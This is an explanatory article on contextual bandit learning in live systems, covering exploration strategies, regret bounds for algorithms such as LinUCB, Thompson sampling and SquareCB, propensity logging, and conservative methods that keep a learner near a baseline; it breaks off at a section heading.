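# Contextual bandit learning in live systems: exploration, exploitation and the safety of online policy updates

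## What a contextual bandit is and why it must gather its own data

A contextual bandit algorithm uses the results of its earlier choices to learn how to make a repeated choice. Each time, it receives some information about the situation, picks one of several options, and observes how that option turned out, but not how the others would have turned out. The standard example is a news website that picks a headline for each visitor. The site knows roughly where the visitor is and what they have read before, shows one headline, and records whether the visitor clicks. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists other uses, including ad placement, web search, pricing, internet routing and medical trials.

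A contextual bandit learns while it is in service, whereas most machine-learning systems train before they go into service. Its users therefore supply its data, and some of them receive an option that the algorithm chose partly to learn about it. The operator has to decide how much of this exploration the algorithm needs and how to keep it from making the service worse.

The name "bandit" comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts, though the original application was the design of medical trials. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered a player who tosses one of two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar for every head. He scored a rule by the money it loses per toss because the player does not know which coin is better. He showed that this loss shrinks to zero if the player tosses the coin with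 the better average so far, except on prearranged, increasingly rare tosses assigned to each coin regardless of its average. *From Ads to Interventions*, a survey of bandit methods for mobile health, identifies a 1979 paper by Michael Woodroofe, motivated by clinical trials, as the first on bandits with contexts. The survey credits the term "contextual bandits" to Langford and Zhang's 2007 conference paper about matching ads to web pages, *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied the idea to Yahoo's front page and reported 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored context, an estimate based on logged traffic rather than a live test.

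### The protocol

Every visit to the news page goes through the same steps.

1. The system observes the context, meaning whatever it knows when it must choose, such as the visitor's location and recent reading.
2. It picks one action from those available, here a headline.
3. It observes the reward for that action, a number that scores the result: 1 for a click, 0 for none.
4. It updates its rule for choosing, and the next visitor arrives.

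With this scoring, the expected reward of a headline is simply its click rate. Langford and Zhang put the protocol formally. On each round, chance draws a context x together with a full list of rewards r₁, …, r_k, one for each of the k actions, from a fixed probability distribution. The algorithm receives x, picks an action a, and learns r_a. The other rewards exist in the model but stay hidden, and this is what partial feedback means. (Terms vary: Slivkins writes "bandit feedback" for this and keeps "partial" for cases in between, such as a shop that sells a song at one price and can infer that the customer would also have paid any lower price.)

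A policy is a rule that assigns each context an action, or a probability for each action. Finding a good policy is different from finding the best single headline. Suppose headline A draws clicks from 5% of readers on any device, while headline B draws clicks from 9% of phone readers and 3% of desktop readers, and the two groups are equally large. B is the better single headline, at 6% overall, but a policy that shows B on phones and A on desktops gets 7%.

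The usual measure of a learner is its regret: the expected reward it loses over time compared with the best policy in a stated class. Over T visits, following Langford and Zhang's definition,

Regret(T) = T × R(best policy in the class) − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where R is a policy's expected reward per visit and, in this formula, r₁ to r_T are the rewards the learner actually collected. The choice of class matters a good deal. A site that always shows B has no regret against a class that contains only "always A" and "always B". Against a class that includes the device-based policy, the same site loses one click per hundred visits. Li and colleagues use the most demanding comparison, the action with the highest expected reward at each single visit. Whatever the class, researchers look first at how regret grows. If it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per visit fades away; if it grows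 in proportion to T, the loss is permanent.

Regret compares the learner with a policy that nobody has yet. The operator of a live site usually makes a more modest comparison, with the baseline policy, the existing and trusted way of choosing, such as an editor's ranking. The formal definition also assumes a fixed distribution for convenience, but real services face non-stationarity, which is change over time in the contexts that arrive or in how rewards follow from actions. Breaking news can alter both within an hour.

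### Supervised learning, A/B tests and reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, the usual way to train a classifier, every example has a correct label. If a program labels a photo of a dog "cat", the correct label shows that "cat" was wrong and "dog" would have been right. One labelled photo therefore scores every possible prediction, which is called full feedback. A click on headline A scores only A, not headline B. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, which describes Microsoft's Decision Service, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) stress that a system's choices determine the data it trains on, and that more data with the same bias does not help. Showing A a million times gives no information about B unless the model assumes some link between the two.

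In an A/B test, the operator fixes two or more policies in advance, sends each a random share of the traffic, and compares the averages. Each policy's score comes only from its own share, so the traffic requirement grows in proportion to the number of policies. A contextual bandit randomizes over actions instead. A visit on which the system happened to choose action B is evidence about every policy that would have chosen B for that visitor, including policies that nobody has written yet. In the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, the data requirement then grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, and they estimate that comparing a billion policies takes as much data as 21 A/B tests (the natural logarithm of a billion is about 20.7). This works only if every action had some minimum probability of selection. The data requirement rises as that minimum falls, and if the minimum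 is zero, no amount of data is enough.

Reinforcement learning is the wider field of learning by acting. In general, each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place, as a move in chess changes the board. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the contextual bandit as the special case with a horizon of one step, in which an action affects its own reward but not the next context. This assumption makes learning far easier, because the algorithm does not have to work out which of many past actions led to a result, but it can be false. Gazi and colleagues point out that people who receive badly delivered prompts from a health app may stop responding or delete the app. Deletion affects every later decision, and a bandit that counts only the response to today's prompt misses that effect. A news site has the same problem when a headline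 gets a click but drives away a regular reader.

### How a greedy learner gets stuck

A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest current estimate and never experiments. An example with two headlines and no contexts shows how this can go wrong.

Headline A has run for a long time, and the site's estimate of its click rate is close to the true value, 5%. Headline B is new, and nobody knows that its true rate is 6%. The site shows B to 20 visitors as a trial and is greedy from then on, always showing the headline with the higher estimate. Each trial visitor has a 94% chance of not clicking, so the chance that none of them clicks is 0.94²⁰, or about 0.29. In that case B's estimate is 0%, while A's stays above zero because its past clicks remain on the record. The site therefore never shows B again, and only showing B could correct its estimate. As long as the policy stays greedy,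 the site loses an average of one click per hundred visits, or 10,000 clicks a day at a million daily visits. An engineer who inspected the records might not notice the problem, because A's estimate is accurate and B's is based on real data.

The true risk that the greedy rule drops B is higher than 0.29. With probability 0.37, B gets exactly one click in its 20 showings, which gives it a rate of 5%, the same as A's. One more showing without a click lowers B's rate to 1 in 21, or 4.8%, and the greedy rule then drops it unless A's long-run average also falls that low.

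A longer trial reduces the risk of abandoning the better option, but by less than the chance of seeing no clicks suggests. With 200 showings, that chance is about 4 in a million, but a learner can abandon the better option after less extreme bad luck. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies a greedy learner that starts with N samples of each of two options. It proves that if the gap between the options is smaller than roughly 1/√N, the probability that the learner never picks the better one again is at least on the order of 1/√N. Ignoring constant factors, a gap of one percentage point meets this condition until N reaches the order of 10,000. Halving this minimum risk takes four times as many samples.

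Users will not always experiment enough on their own, even when they have a selfish reason to. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models users who each make several choices in a row and so have a reason to try things early in their own run. Every user can see all earlier results, and each choice carries a small cost. Even so, for runs of any fixed length, there is a positive probability that the whole population gives up on the better option after a limited number of tries, and regret grows in proportion to time. The model is very stylized, with two options and perfectly calculating users.

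The remedy is exploration, which means choosing an action partly to learn about it. Suppose the site picks at random between the two headlines on one visit in ten and is greedy on the rest. B now gets at least one visit in twenty on average, however badly it starts. Estimating B's click rate to within one percentage point (two standard errors) takes about 2,300 showings, or some 45,000 visits if B gets only one in twenty. Once the site has switched to B, it loses one click in 2,000 visits by still showing A at random, compared with 20 for a site stuck on A.

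That calculation leaves out several drawbacks of exploration. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, point out that the visitor who gets the experimental option bears a risk mainly for the benefit of later visitors, which may be unfair. Exploration also complicates the system and needs engineering support, and where users make the choice themselves, a platform cannot force them to try something new. According to Slivkins and colleagues, a greedy policy that uses contexts can either succeed or fail. If visitors are varied enough and rewards follow a simple enough model, that variety can supply the data that exploration would otherwise have to gather.

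### The loop in a live system

Agarwal and colleagues organize the Decision Service as a loop with four stages: explore (where the system randomizes its choice), log, learn and deploy.

The exploring component receives the context and draws an action at random from the probabilities that the current policy assigns. At that moment it records the context, the action and the action's propensity, which is the probability the policy gave that action. Under the one-in-ten scheme above, the headline with the higher estimate has a propensity of 0.95 and the other 0.05. An analyst needs these numbers to know how lopsided the data are and to correct for the imbalance by giving more weight to the rarer choices.

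The logging component joins each decision to its reward, which may arrive seconds or days later, often through a separate data system. If the learner trained on rewards as they arrived, it would be biased towards actions whose good results come quickly. Agarwal and colleagues give clickbait as an example. The Decision Service therefore holds every decision for the same fixed time and enters a default reward, such as 0, if none has arrived by then. The log must also preserve the context as it was when the algorithm chose, since other programs may later update the visitor's profile. It must record the algorithm's own choice too, because if an editor replaces the headline and the log keeps only the replacement, the recorded propensity belongs to a different action.

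The learning component trains a new policy from the joined records (context, action, reward, propensity) continuously rather than in occasional batches, mainly because of non-stationarity. Most online training methods become less sensitive to new data the longer they run, so the Decision Service either resets that sensitivity from time to time or holds it constant.

To deploy a new policy, the system stores it and the component that serves visitors downloads it. Exploration then continues with the new policy. Until the first policy has been trained, the system makes choices using a default supplied by the operator. The Decision Service can take as little as 7 seconds to produce a policy trained on a newly submitted event. This speed is useful when news breaks, but it also means that a bad update can reach visitors within seconds, without anyone having looked at it.

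### Three meanings of "safe"

People use "safe" for three different properties of such a system, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

One requirement is that the learner's total reward stay close to what the baseline policy would have earned on the same visits. For example, a site might require at least 95% of the baseline's clicks. This allows bad individual choices as long as the others make up for them. Suppose the baseline is headline A, with a click rate of 5%, and the site gives one visit in twenty to a new headline whose true rate is 1%. The overall rate is then 4.8%, or 96% of the baseline's, which meets the requirement.

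Another safety requirement is that no single action may break a set limit, whatever the average result. If the new headline is false and defamatory, it breaks such a limit even if it barely affects total clicks, as does a drug dose above the permitted maximum. Gazi and colleagues name the risks of harming people, burdening them or driving them away as reasons to limit exploration wherever a system deals with humans. A guarantee about totals cannot ensure that each person's treatment stays within a limit, so the operator has to enforce the limit at each choice, for example by removing forbidden actions before the algorithm picks.

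The remaining sense is operational, meaning that a person or an automated check notices a faulty update and restores the earlier policy. The Decision Service supports this by estimating in real time, from the logged data, how a default policy would have performed on the same traffic. Operators can set it to raise an alert or restore the previous policy when the new one falls too far below that estimate. This does not prevent losses before the alarm, and it works only if the logged propensities are correct. It can also miss faults that the reward does not capture. If a faulty update fills the page with clickbait, clicks go up, and a comparison based on clicks will not trigger a rollback.

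## Proofs about learning speed: how the main algorithms explore

A site that picks a random headline on one visit in ten will eventually stop favoring the wrong one, but it will also keep showing headlines it has enough data to rule out. The main contextual bandit algorithms differ in how they decide which options still need a trial, and researchers compare them by proving bounds on regret. An upper bound limits one algorithm's regret in every situation that meets certain assumptions. A lower bound means that every algorithm has at least that much regret in some situation. If the two bounds grow at the same rate, no other algorithm can do better in the worst case, except by a constant factor.

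A proof of this kind covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has tested. It cannot show that a particular site meets them, and because it covers the worst case, its bound may be far higher than the actual regret at that site.

In the formulas below, K is the number of actions, T the number of visits, and d the number of features (the numbers that describe a visitor and a headline). Bounds given as "of order √T" omit constants and logarithmic factors.

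### Explore-first and epsilon-greedy

Explore-first shows every headline a fixed number of times, then commits to the one with the best average. Slivkins calls its performance during the first phase "terrible", because a headline that is obviously failing is still shown the full number of times. Epsilon-greedy spreads the exploration across visits.

1. It estimates the reward of each action, from past averages or from a model that uses the context.
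2. With probability 1 − ε, it takes the action with the highest estimate.
3. With probability ε, it picks uniformly at random among all K actions.

The leading action therefore has probability 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other action has ε/K. If ε stays constant, random choices keep adding to the loss, and *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) notes that the regret bound is then only linear in T. Slivkins analyses a version in which ε shrinks as (K log t / t)^(1/3), where t is the number of visits so far. With three headlines, this version explores on about 27% of visits around the thousandth visitor and 3.5% around the millionth.

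The proof in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) balances two sources of lost reward. Random choices lose at most εT. They also guarantee each action about εt/K trials by visit t, so the estimate of its average reward is off by roughly √(K/(εt)), and acting on these estimates loses about √(KT/ε) in total. Raising ε increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two are equal when ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), and each is then K^(1/3)T^(2/3). For three headlines and a million visits, ignoring logarithms, ε is 1.4% and each source accounts for up to 14,000 lost clicks.

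### LinUCB and OFUL: a bonus for uncertainty

A site with 1,000 kinds of visitor could run a separate learner for each kind, but the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of kinds, so it would be about 32 times as large as for a single kind. A model that shares information across visitors avoids this. LinUCB, which Li and colleagues designed for Yahoo's front page, assumes that a headline's expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights. For each headline, it stores a matrix A, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector b. Whenever a visitor with feature vector x sees the headline, LinUCB adds xxᵀ to A and x times the reward to b. A visit then goes as follows.

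1. The algorithm estimates each headline's weights as θ̂ = A⁻¹b. This is ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the weights near zero while data are scarce.
2. It gives each headline the score xᵀθ̂ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).
3. It shows the headline with the highest score and updates that headline's A and b.

The second term of the score is a bonus for uncertainty, and α sets its size. Suppose the only features are two indicators, one for phone readers and one for desktop readers, and the site has shown a headline to 9,999 phone readers and 99 desktop readers. The bonus is then α/100 on phones and α/10 on desktops, so the headline gets extra trials mainly where the site has little data on it.

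This rule follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Suppose the true reward of every action lies within an interval, its estimate plus or minus its bonus. The rule chooses the action whose interval has the highest upper end, which must be at least as high as the best action's true reward. The loss on the visit therefore cannot exceed the width of the chosen action's interval. A large loss can occur only when that interval is wide, and the visit then makes it narrower.

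The size of α matters a great deal. The formula of Li and colleagues, 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), gives 2.36 at an error rate δ of 5%. With no features beyond a constant, a new headline that nobody clicks would be shown about 2,200 times in a row before an established headline with a 5% click rate replaced it. With α at 0.2, it would be shown about 16 times. Li and colleagues say that their value may be too cautious and that tuning it can raise the total reward.

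Their formula also has a theoretical flaw. It treats past rewards as independent, but LinUCB's earlier results influence which headlines it shows next and so which data it collects. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, lists Li and colleagues among several authors who made this mistake, and gives a correct confidence set, the range of weights still plausible given the data. This set is an ellipsoid around the ridge estimate, and with probability 1 − δ it contains the true weights at every step, however the algorithm chose its actions. The paper's algorithm, OFUL, considers every pair of an available action and a plausible set of weights, and takes the action from the pair with the highest predicted reward. Its score has the same form as LinUCB's, with α replaced by a radius that grows roughly as √(d log t). In the paper's simulations,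 the new confidence set cut regret by about a factor of ten compared with an earlier algorithm of the same type.

In *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) dealt with the dependence differently. They could not analyse LinUCB directly, so they proved a bound for SupLinUCB, a more complicated variant that sorts its data into groups within which the rewards are independent.

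### Thompson sampling: acting on a random draw

Thompson sampling, which dates to a 1933 paper, explores by random sampling instead of adding a bonus. The algorithm keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible model weights given the data so far. On each visit it draws one set of weights from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if those weights were correct, and updates the posterior with the result. It therefore chooses each action with the posterior probability that the action is best.

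Suppose the posterior for headline A's click rate centres on 5% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and headline B's centres on 4% with a standard deviation of 1 point. If both distributions are bell-shaped, B's draw beats A's on about 16% of visits. If further showings leave B's centre at 4% but shrink its standard deviation to 0.3 points, B's draw wins on fewer than 0.1% of visits. Exploration therefore decreases as uncertainty does, without anyone having to set an exploration rate.

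*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) gave the first nontrivial regret bound for contextual Thompson sampling. The algorithm draws weights from a normal distribution centred on the ridge estimate, and the bound holds even if the rewards are not normally distributed. To make the proof work, Agrawal and Goyal widen the distribution by a factor of √(9d ln(T/δ)), which is 55 for 20 features, a million visits and a δ of 5%. The theorem therefore covers an algorithm that explores far more than sampling from the ordinary Bayesian posterior would.

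### Policy cover: keeping several good policies in play

OFUL and linear Thompson sampling both assume a linear reward model. Policy-cover methods assume no reward model and work with a list of candidate policies, which may be enormous. The algorithm in *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) maintains weights over these policies. On each visit, it draws a policy according to the weights and favors the action that policy recommends, while giving every action at least a small probability μ of being chosen.

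The algorithm recalculates the weights only occasionally. When it does, it first scores every policy from the log, dividing each reward by the propensity of the action that produced it. A click on an action that had a 5% chance of being chosen therefore counts as 20 clicks. It then looks for weights that meet two requirements.

- The average estimated regret of the weighted policies must be small, which favours policies that have done well.
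- For each policy on the list, take the probability that the mixture gives to that policy's recommended action, and average 1/probability over past visitors. The result must not exceed 2K plus a term that grows with the policy's estimated regret.

The second requirement controls exploration. With three actions, a policy that looks as good as the best one has a limit of 6, so the algorithm must choose its recommendations with a probability of roughly one in six or more. A policy that looks bad has a much higher limit, so the algorithm can mostly ignore it. The minimum μ also shrinks over time. With three actions, a billion policies and a δ of 5%, the published formula gives 3.9% per action after 10,000 visits and 0.4% after a million.

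Checking a billion policies one at a time is impractical, so the algorithm uses a supervised-learning program that can find the best policy for a given table of contexts and rewards. Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues prove that the number of calls to this program grows only as √(KT/log N), where N is the number of policies. In the example, that is a few hundred calls over a million visits, ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier algorithm with the same regret, from a paper nicknamed the "monster", needed on the order of T⁵ calls.

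The experiment used a simplified variant of the algorithm without a proven guarantee. On 781,265 news documents, with feedback only on the category it chose, the variant misclassified 5.3%, compared with 14.8% for epsilon-greedy and 5.1% for a classifier that saw every correct label. It did best with a cover of just one policy and a small, shrinking amount of random choice, so the test provides little evidence about the value of a large cover.

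### Inverse gap weighting: SquareCB

In *Beyond UCB*, Foster and Rakhlin (2020) wanted a method that would work with any prediction model, including neural networks, and add almost no computation to running the model. Their algorithm, SquareCB, reuses a rule that Abe and Long published in 1999.

1. The model predicts the reward of each of the K actions in the current context.
2. Each action other than the leader gets probability 1/(K + γ × gap), where the gap is the leader's predicted reward minus that action's, and γ is a positive number that the operator sets.
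3. The leader gets the remaining probability.
4. The algorithm draws an action, observes the reward, and passes the result to the model as an ordinary training example.

Suppose the model predicts click rates of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02 for three headlines. At γ = 100, the second headline is shown with probability 1/(3 + 100 × 0.02) = 1/5, or 0.20. The third is shown with probability 1/(3 + 100 × 0.08) = 1/11, or about 0.09, which leaves about 0.71 for the first. The table compares this with epsilon-greedy at 30% and with a higher γ. Its last column assumes that the predictions are right.

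| Method | Predicted 0.10 | Predicted 0.08 | Predicted 0.02 | Clicks lost per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 30% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Inverse gap weighting, γ = 100 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Inverse gap weighting, γ = 1000 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

At γ = 100, inverse gap weighting loses slightly more expected reward than epsilon-greedy, but it gives the close competitor more than twice as many visits as the weak headline. Epsilon-greedy gives the two equal shares, and would do so even if their predictions were 0.099 and 0.001. At γ = 1000, the leader takes 94% of visits, and the close competitor gets between three and four times as many as the weak headline. The expected loss from exploring any one action is gap/(K + γ × gap), which is always below 1/γ, so the operator can cap the expected loss from each alternative by choosing γ.

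In the theorem, γ is about √(KT/E), where E is the extra squared error that the model accumulates over T visits compared with the best model of its type. For a linear model with 20 features and three headlines, γ is roughly 117 for a million visits and 980 for a hundred million. The two settings in the table therefore correspond to a short and a long deployment.

The proof bounds the expected regret on a single visit by 2K/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared prediction error. Summing this bound over T visits and choosing γ to balance the two terms gives regret of order √(KTE). Any expected regret above 2K/γ on a visit therefore requires prediction error, which soon becomes small if the model learns to predict well.

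In 2020, Foster and Rakhlin knew of no large-scale deployment that used a general-purpose algorithm with provably optimal regret. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) presents another fast method. It meets the optimality conditions behind policy cover without computing a cover, again assuming that the reward model is correct.

### Regret bounds and the square root

The table gives the order of each proved upper bound. N is the number of candidate policies, and E is the model's extra squared error.

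| Algorithm | Regret, without logarithms of T | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | (K log N)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | Fixed distribution of contexts and rewards |
| OFUL | d√T | Linear rewards |
| SupLinUCB | √(dT) | Linear rewards, finite number of actions |
| Thompson sampling | The smaller of d^(3/2)√T and d√(T log K) | Linear rewards |
| Policy cover | √(KT log N) | Fixed distribution of contexts and rewards |
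| SquareCB | √(KTE), or √(dKT) for linear models | The model class contains the true reward function |

Over a million visits, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Over a billion, they are about 32,000 and a million.

The square root comes from the accuracy of averages. An average of n noisy results typically misses the true value by about 1/√n, so after a million visits a site can barely detect a difference of 0.001 between two click rates. If that is the true difference, a learner may choose wrongly on a large share of the visits and lose up to 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 clicks, which is √T. If the difference is 0.01, the learner can detect it in about 10,000 trials, losing 0.01 clicks on each, or 100 in all. If it is 0.0001, even choosing wrongly every time loses only 100 clicks. The worst case is a difference between these two, just too small to detect in the time available.

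No algorithm can avoid this case. With K actions to test, each gets about T/K visits, so the smallest detectable difference rises to √(K/T) and the loss becomes √(KT), which is the lower bound for bandits without contexts. Chu and colleagues extend the argument to features by dividing the visits into about d/2 blocks, each with its own pair of competing actions. What the learner finds out in one block doesn't help in the next, so the losses add up to √(dT), provided that d² is no larger than T. If the number of actions is unlimited, the lower bound rises to d√T, which OFUL matches. The bound for Thompson sampling is then higher by a factor of √d, but this may be a weakness of the proof rather than the algorithm. Agrawal and Goyal cite experiments in which Thompson sampling had lower long-run regret than the best-known confidence-bound methods.

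Epsilon-greedy has a slower rate because its proof counts only the random visits as a reliable source of information, and those visits choose actions without using what the algorithm has learned. The other algorithms direct their trials to actions that could still be the best. Separate exploration phases can still achieve the optimal rate in some settings. *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) shows that alternating between exploration and exploitation achieves the optimal d√T when the actions fill the surface of a sphere, where a slightly wrong choice loses very little reward.

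The lowest achievable regret is higher for more flexible models. Foster and Rakhlin show that for neural networks whose weights satisfy certain size limits, the best possible regret rate is T^(3/4), or about 32,000 at a million visits. The √T rate therefore depends on using a model simple enough to learn quickly.

Without contexts, if the best action beats the next by a fixed margin, good algorithms have regret that grows only with log T. Foster and Rakhlin prove that this does not hold for contextual bandits in general. They construct problems in which the margin is 0.25 in every context, yet any algorithm has regret of at least √T/16. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, identify when it does hold. Roughly, the nearly optimal policies must all differ from the best one in the same small set of contexts,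 so that the learner can rule them out together. Their algorithm, AdaCB, adapts to this condition without knowing whether it holds. They suggest this would be useful in clinical trials, where needless randomization may be unethical.

### Which algorithms leave usable propensities

Estimating another policy's value from the log requires a known propensity above zero for every action that policy might take. Regret bounds don't cover this requirement, and the algorithms differ widely in how well they meet it.

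LinUCB and OFUL always take the action with the highest score. The chosen action has probability 1 and the others 0, so the log contains no randomized comparison between actions for the same context. Explore-first also stops randomizing once it commits, so only the records from its first phase are useful for such comparisons. An operator can add a small share of random choices to LinUCB, but those choices add regret, as they do in epsilon-greedy.

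Thompson sampling gives every action some chance of being chosen, but it chooses by drawing model weights, without computing the action probabilities. With two actions and normal distributions, a standard formula gives these probabilities. With more actions, the system usually has to estimate them by repeating the draw many times and counting how often each action is chosen. Estimating a probability of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 draws for a single visit.

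Epsilon-greedy, policy cover and SquareCB calculate the probabilities before they draw the action, so the system can log them without further computation. Das, Radji and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, chose their algorithm partly for this reason, because exact probabilities help with later evaluation. Even a known probability can be small enough to make later estimates noisy. In the example with three headlines, a click on the weakest one counts as 10 clicks in a later estimate under epsilon-greedy and as 83 under inverse gap weighting at γ = 1000. The latter setting loses the fewest clicks while it runs, but it leaves the noisiest data about the weakest headline, because a few lucky clicks can distort the estimate.

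### If the reward model is wrong

The proofs for OFUL, Thompson sampling and SquareCB all assume that some model in the class gives the true expected rewards. In the earlier example, headline A has a click rate of 5% on all devices, while headline B has 9% on phones and 3% on desktops. A model that adds a headline effect to a device effect cannot represent this pattern. Fitted to equal amounts of data from all four combinations, it predicts that B beats A by one percentage point on both devices. A site that follows the model always shows B and never finds the better policy, which is to show B on phones and A on desktops. Each of the four predictions stays wrong by 1.5 points however much data the site collects.

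Foster and Rakhlin prove that SquareCB's regret then gains a term of order ε√K × T, where ε now stands for the largest error of the best available model. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives the same term. The term grows in proportion to T, so the loss per visit never fades, but it is small when ε is small. The guarantee requires the operator to cap γ at about √(2K)/ε, which is 133 in the example with two headlines. With γ at that cap and a predicted gap of one point, SquareCB would show A on 30% of visits indefinitely.

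Policy cover does not need a correct reward model, because its proof compares the learner with the best policy on the list. If every policy on the list is poor, the learner can match the best of them and still perform badly.

### If rewards change

The proofs for OFUL, Thompson sampling and SquareCB hold however the mix of visitors changes, as long as the relationship between context and reward stays the same. The proof for policy cover holds only if both stay fixed.

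*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Das and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single abrupt change in rewards can give epsilon-greedy a regret of at least T/8, whatever the value of ε. In the proof's example, which has no contexts, one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give 0. About halfway through, one of the others starts to give 1. Its average still includes all the earlier zeros, so the algorithm must try it about as many times again to bring the average up to 0.5. A higher ε makes these new trials happen faster, but it also means more zeros before the change and more regret from random choices. Exploration alone does not solve the problem if the algorithm gives old and new data equal weight. The paper cites earlier algorithms that give less weight to old data for this reason.

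Das and colleagues deal with a milder kind of change. They model groups of users whose circumstances shift over time, such as farmers testing fertilizers over several seasons. They prove regret of order d√(κT), where κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest noise variance. For κ = 4, drift at most doubles the bound. But they assume that context affects only how noisy an action's results are, not their average. A drought that makes one fertilizer better than another would violate that assumption, as would breaking news that makes readers lose interest in sport.

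### If feedback arrives late or in batches

In the standard protocol, the learner sees each reward before the next visitor arrives, but in live systems rewards often arrive later. Between updates, LinUCB gives the same headline to every visitor with the same features, so if its optimism leads it to pick a poor headline, all of them see it. Thompson sampling makes a new random draw for each visitor, so its choices vary. Agrawal and Goyal report that in earlier experiments by Chapelle and Li, Thompson sampling handled delayed or batched feedback better than other methods.

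Linear bandit algorithms can keep regret low without frequent updates. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a version of OFUL that recalculates its estimate only when the data have become substantially more informative. The number of recalculations grows with log T, and in a simulation this version had similar regret with about 350 times less computation. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (Ruan, Yang and Zhou, 2020) proves that when contexts can arrive in any order, a learner needs nearly d log T policy changes to achieve optimal regret. For 20 features and a million visits, d log T is about 276, ignoring constant factors. In principle, an operator could therefore inspect each new policy before it goes live and still achieve the optimal rate.

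That result lets the learner decide when to update. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) finds that fixed batches are harder. The number of batches needed to match a learner that updates after every visit grows as a power of T if contexts can arrive in any order. If contexts come from a fixed distribution, fewer than log T batches can be enough, even for an algorithm that never explores on purpose.

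### What the bounds say about the first weeks

Regret bounds describe how regret grows over long periods, and their constants can make them useless early on. For example, SquareCB might choose among three headlines, with 20 features and a δ of 5%, on a site where the best policy gets clicks from 10% of visitors. Over the first million visits, the published bound is about 129,000 lost clicks. The best policy would get only 100,000 clicks in that time, so even a system that got none would satisfy the bound. Over a hundred million visits, the bound is about 1.5 million lost clicks, or 15% of the 10 million the best policy would get.

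Much of this excess comes from conservative proofs. The basic confidence interval in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* has to hold for any rewards between 0 and 1 and at every moment of a million-visit run. It takes about 648,000 showings to narrow to plus or minus one percentage point, while ordinary statistics requires 2,300 for a 6% click rate. Real learners usually do much better than their bounds, but the proofs don't establish how much better.

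Small deployments may never make enough decisions for a regret bound to be informative. A health app that makes two decisions a day for 90 days makes 180 decisions per person. With 20 features, d√T is about 268, which is more than the 180 points a perfect policy could earn if each decision scored at most 1. Gazi and colleagues describe limited interaction and changing environments as the two main obstacles to using such algorithms with people.

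A bound on total regret also does not show when the losses occur. Suppose the best policy on a site gets clicks on 5% of visits, and a learner loses 10,000 clicks over a million visits. It might have lost one click per hundred visits throughout, which few people would notice, or it might have got no clicks on the first 200,000 visits and matched the best policy afterwards. The regret is the same in both cases, but an operator would probably have shut down the second system long before it recovered.

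## Proofs about safety: keeping a learner close to a baseline while it learns

A learner can satisfy a regret bound and still get no clicks on its first 200,000 visits. To prevent this, an operator can require that, at every point in the run, the learner's total reward stay close to what the baseline policy would have earned by then. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) presents algorithms that meet this requirement and proves how much regret it adds. Its example is a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns money from clicks on its landing page and can never afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue.

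In their setting there are no contexts, and the baseline is a single default action with expected reward μ₀. If μ(a_s) is the expected reward of the action chosen on visit s, the requirement is

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every t

where α is the shortfall the operator will tolerate, 0.1 for Zonlex. (It has nothing to do with the α in LinUCB's bonus.) Wu and colleagues call the left side minus the right side the budget. Every visit on the default action adds αμ₀ to it, and every trial of an action worth less than (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

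In the simplest strategy, the learner plays the default action until its budget covers the worst-case regret of the whole run, then switches to an ordinary bandit algorithm. With four new actions and a million visits, that regret is around √(4 × 1,000,000) = 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the default yields a reward of 0.5 per visit, each visit adds 0.05 to the budget, so the learner has to play the default for 40,000 visits before it switches. A longer run requires more of these visits.

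Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues recommend, builds up its budget a little at a time. It tries a new action whenever a pessimistic estimate of the budget would stay at or above zero, and otherwise plays the default. The extra regret is of order K/(αμ₀), where K is the number of new actions. In the example this is 80, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Wu and colleagues also prove that extra regret of this order is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the operator checks the total only once, at the end.

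### Conservative Linear UCB

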